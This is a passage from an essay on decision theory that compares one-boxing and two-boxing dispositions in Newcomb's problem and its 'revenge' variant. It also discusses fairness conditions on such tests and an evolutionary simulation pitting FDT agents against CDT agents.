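Let p be the chance that she will face the original problem and q the chance that she will face the revenge case. A disposition to one-box gains her $999,000 in the original and loses her $1,000,000 in the revenge case, so it is better when

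p × $999,000 > q × $1,000,000,

that is, when q/p is below 0.999. If the two cases are equally likely, the disposition to two-box is slightly better.

The threshold also depends on how accurate the forecasts are. If the predictor and the demon are both right 99% of the time, it hardly changes. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time and the demon only 75%, the one-boxing disposition gains $979,000 in the original case and loses $500,000 in the revenge case. The one-boxing disposition is then better as long as the revenge case is less than about 1.96 times as likely as the original.

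Schwarz concludes that we can't say which disposition would serve someone better without knowing more about the world. He expects defenders of FDT to complain that Newcomb's Revenge is unfair, but he thinks it is as fair as Newcomb's problem. The demon in Newcomb's problem favours people disposed to one-box, and the demon in Newcomb's Revenge favours people disposed to two-box.

Greene's conditions don't seem to exclude the revenge case, because the demon's rule depends on what the agent would do in a certain problem, not on her theory, and followers of different theories might all two-box in that problem. Yudkowsky's restriction does exclude the revenge case, because the payoff depends on a decision that the agent may never face.

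There is a reason to draw the line where Yudkowsky does. In Newcomb's problem, anyone who takes one box probably gets the million, however she arrived at her choice, whereas in Newcomb's Revenge, nothing she could choose raises her chance of getting it. That makes the demon's reward more like a payment for having a certain gene. Schwarz overlooks this difference when he claims that the cases look completely analogous.

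But the restriction also excludes some familiar rewards. An employer choosing a night guard may prefer someone who would return a lost wallet, even if the guard will never find one. Ruling out such cases also rules out many of the benefits of being known as trustworthy, and these benefits are among the best reasons to take Newcomb's problem seriously.

The restriction also can't protect one-boxing when an agent faces both problems. Suppose she knows she will face each once, with perfect forecasts. If she takes one box in the original, she gets $1,000,000 there and $1,000 in the revenge case, totaling $1,001,000. If she takes both boxes in the original, she gets $1,000 there and $1,001,000 in the revenge case, totaling $1,002,000. The payoffs now depend only on decisions she faces, so the combined problem is decision-determined, and Gloria would take both boxes in the original.

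### How common are such demons?

Another reply is that revenge cases are too rare to matter. A reader of Schwarz's post argued that people constantly give others power over them, or make themselves vulnerable, based on a judgement of character. These situations can have the same structure as Newcomb's problem. People do better in them if they are disposed to forgo some gain rather than abuse the trust, and demons who punish this disposition are rare.

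The hitchhiker case suggests why this might be so. The driver profits from picking up people who will pay, so he has a selfish reason to reward them. The demon in Newcomb's Revenge has a less obvious motive. But a dishonest firm might look for staff who would cheat a customer when they could get away with it. For someone who spends a career among such firms, q could be larger than p.

A commenter in the same discussion, apparently Schwarz, questions whether rewards for trustworthiness support FDT, since real people care about integrity and each other as well as money. As with blackmail, someone who would hate to cheat the driver can pay him and still follow CDT.

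That seems right about most of the ordinary examples, though it doesn't help a selfish hitchhiker. It also makes the frequency of trust in everyday life a poor estimate of p. People usually earn trust through a general decency that leads them to treat others well, and a decent person could take both of the predictor's boxes without wronging anybody. To compare p with q, we would need to know how often other people respond to something closer to a readiness to leave money behind for no further benefit.

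### Letting the theories compete

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) uses a simulation in the hope of settling some of these questions without more philosophical argument. Computer agents that follow different theories play a game repeatedly. After each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents, with a bias towards the highest earners, and removes 1%, with a bias towards the lowest earners. It also gives 0.1% of the agents a new type at random. In Greene's terms, the simulation varies theories rather than acts.

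The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 10 and leaves the other with 1. The population of 10,000 begins with equal numbers of three types:

- Defectors, who stand for followers of CDT.
- Cooperators, who always cooperate.
- FDT agents, who choose after receiving a signal of the other player's type. The signal is right 90% of the time.

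In the first generation, FDT agents do best by cooperating when the signal identifies a fellow FDT agent and defecting otherwise. Topper's expected payoffs, broken down by opponent, are:

| | Against a Defector | Against a Cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 4 | 10 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.30 | 3.1 |
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |

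FDT agents do slightly worse than Defectors against both of the other types, because the signal is sometimes wrong. Their whole advantage comes from meeting each other. FDT agents came to dominate the population, and they also did well in six runs with random payoffs. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they found it best always to defect and did no better than Defectors. They began to take over when the signal was right about 65% of the time.

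When Defectors started with a large majority, FDT agents still won in the end, but this depended on the random changes of type. Without them, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

This game doesn't seem to meet Greene's condition on rewards. The signal identifies the theory a player follows, not what the player will do. FDT agents cooperate with each other but exploit a Cooperator, even though it is certain to cooperate. An agent that behaved exactly like an FDT agent but sent a different signal would lose most of the benefit.

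The second game, Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, is closer to a proper test. The predictor considers only what an agent would do on seeing both boxes full. Topper used prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor with 99% accuracy, so FDT agents can expect 9,910 a round and CDT agents 1,100. FDT agents took over so quickly that after 200 generations, a population that started with only CDT agents looked the same as one that started evenly split.

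More generally, let H be the large prize, L the small one and a the predictor's accuracy. An agent that would leave the small prize can expect aH + (1 − a)L, and one that would take both can expect (1 − a)H + L. Leaving the small prize is better when

L/H < 2 − 1/a.

At 60% accuracy, for example, the small prize must be less than a third of the large one. Topper ran the game six more times with random prizes and a random accuracy between 50% and 100%, and FDT agents took over in three runs. In the other three, these agents gained nothing by leaving the small prize, so they behaved like followers of CDT. If the prizes are two random draws from the same range, then by the inequality, leaving the small prize should be better in about 61% of such settings.

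In the last game, players guess a number from 0 to 100 and earn more the closer they are to two-thirds of the average guess. With equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and random guessers, Topper calculates that FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and CDT agents guess 23.68. But in the program, CDT agents can't predict each other's guesses, a limitation Topper acknowledges. Nothing in CDT rules out such predictions, so the result reflects how the program represents CDT more than it reflects CDT itself. If CDT agents could predict each other's guesses, both types would guess 20, and both would be right.

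The choice of games matters even more than these details. Other players or a predictor can reward FDT agents for their disposition in the first two games, and nobody penalises them for it in any of the three games. Suppose we add rounds of Newcomb's Revenge to the second game, with the same prizes. The demon in these rounds is right 99% of the time about who would take both boxes on seeing them full. Agents disposed to leave the small prize would gain 8,810 in each ordinary round and lose 9,800 in each revenge round. If more than about 47% of the rounds were revenge rounds, agents that always take both boxes would earn more and take over.

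An FDT agent that knew about this mixture could protect itself by taking both boxes in the ordinary rounds too. This flexibility is an advantage over a fixed habit of one-boxing. But we can't learn from the simulation how often each kind of problem occurs outside it.

### If no disposition is best everywhere

Greene suspects that no decision theory gets the best results in every proper test. He is right if Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge both count as proper tests. The best disposition for Newcomb's problem is to take one box in it, but the best disposition for Newcomb's Revenge is to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so nobody can have the best disposition for both tests.

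Excluding the revenge case may not be enough to avoid this conclusion. Suppose a predictor hides $1,000,000 in one of ten boxes, and each player may open one. The predictor works out how likely a follower of some theory T is to open each box, and puts the money in the least likely one. A follower of T then has at most a 10% chance of finding it. Someone who follows another theory and knows how the predictor chose can repeat the calculation and open the right box. Yet the boxes are the same for everyone, and the payoff depends only on which box a player opens.

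The predictor's rule singles out T, but it applies to every player alike, and the predictor could run a program without knowing that the program follows T. To exclude the case as unfair, we would have to say when a calculation amounts to consulting a particular theory, which is hard to do in general. Gloria avoids this difficulty only because Yudkowsky supposes that she knows how much every decision in a problem would pay. In this problem, if T is her own way of deciding, she can't use that knowledge to find the money.

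Greene doesn't regard the lack of a universally best theory as a defeat. Causal theorists say that the rational act is the one most effective in the situation at hand, even though no act is effective in every situation. Similarly, he suggests, someone who tests theories can say that the rational act is the one recommended by the theory that does best in the problem at hand.

The parallel is incomplete because an agent can choose a different act in each situation but brings the same overall disposition to all of them. If she follows Greene's suggestion one problem at a time, she takes one box in Newcomb's problem and both in the revenge case, but the demon still leaves her with $1,000. Following the most successful theory in each problem therefore doesn't give her that theory's success.

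She could instead choose one disposition for all the problems she might meet, weighting each problem by how likely it is, as Meacham's cohesive decision theory and the policy version of FDT recommend. That handles the revenge case sensibly, but it makes one-boxing depend on how common such demons are, which has nothing to do with the boxes in front of her.
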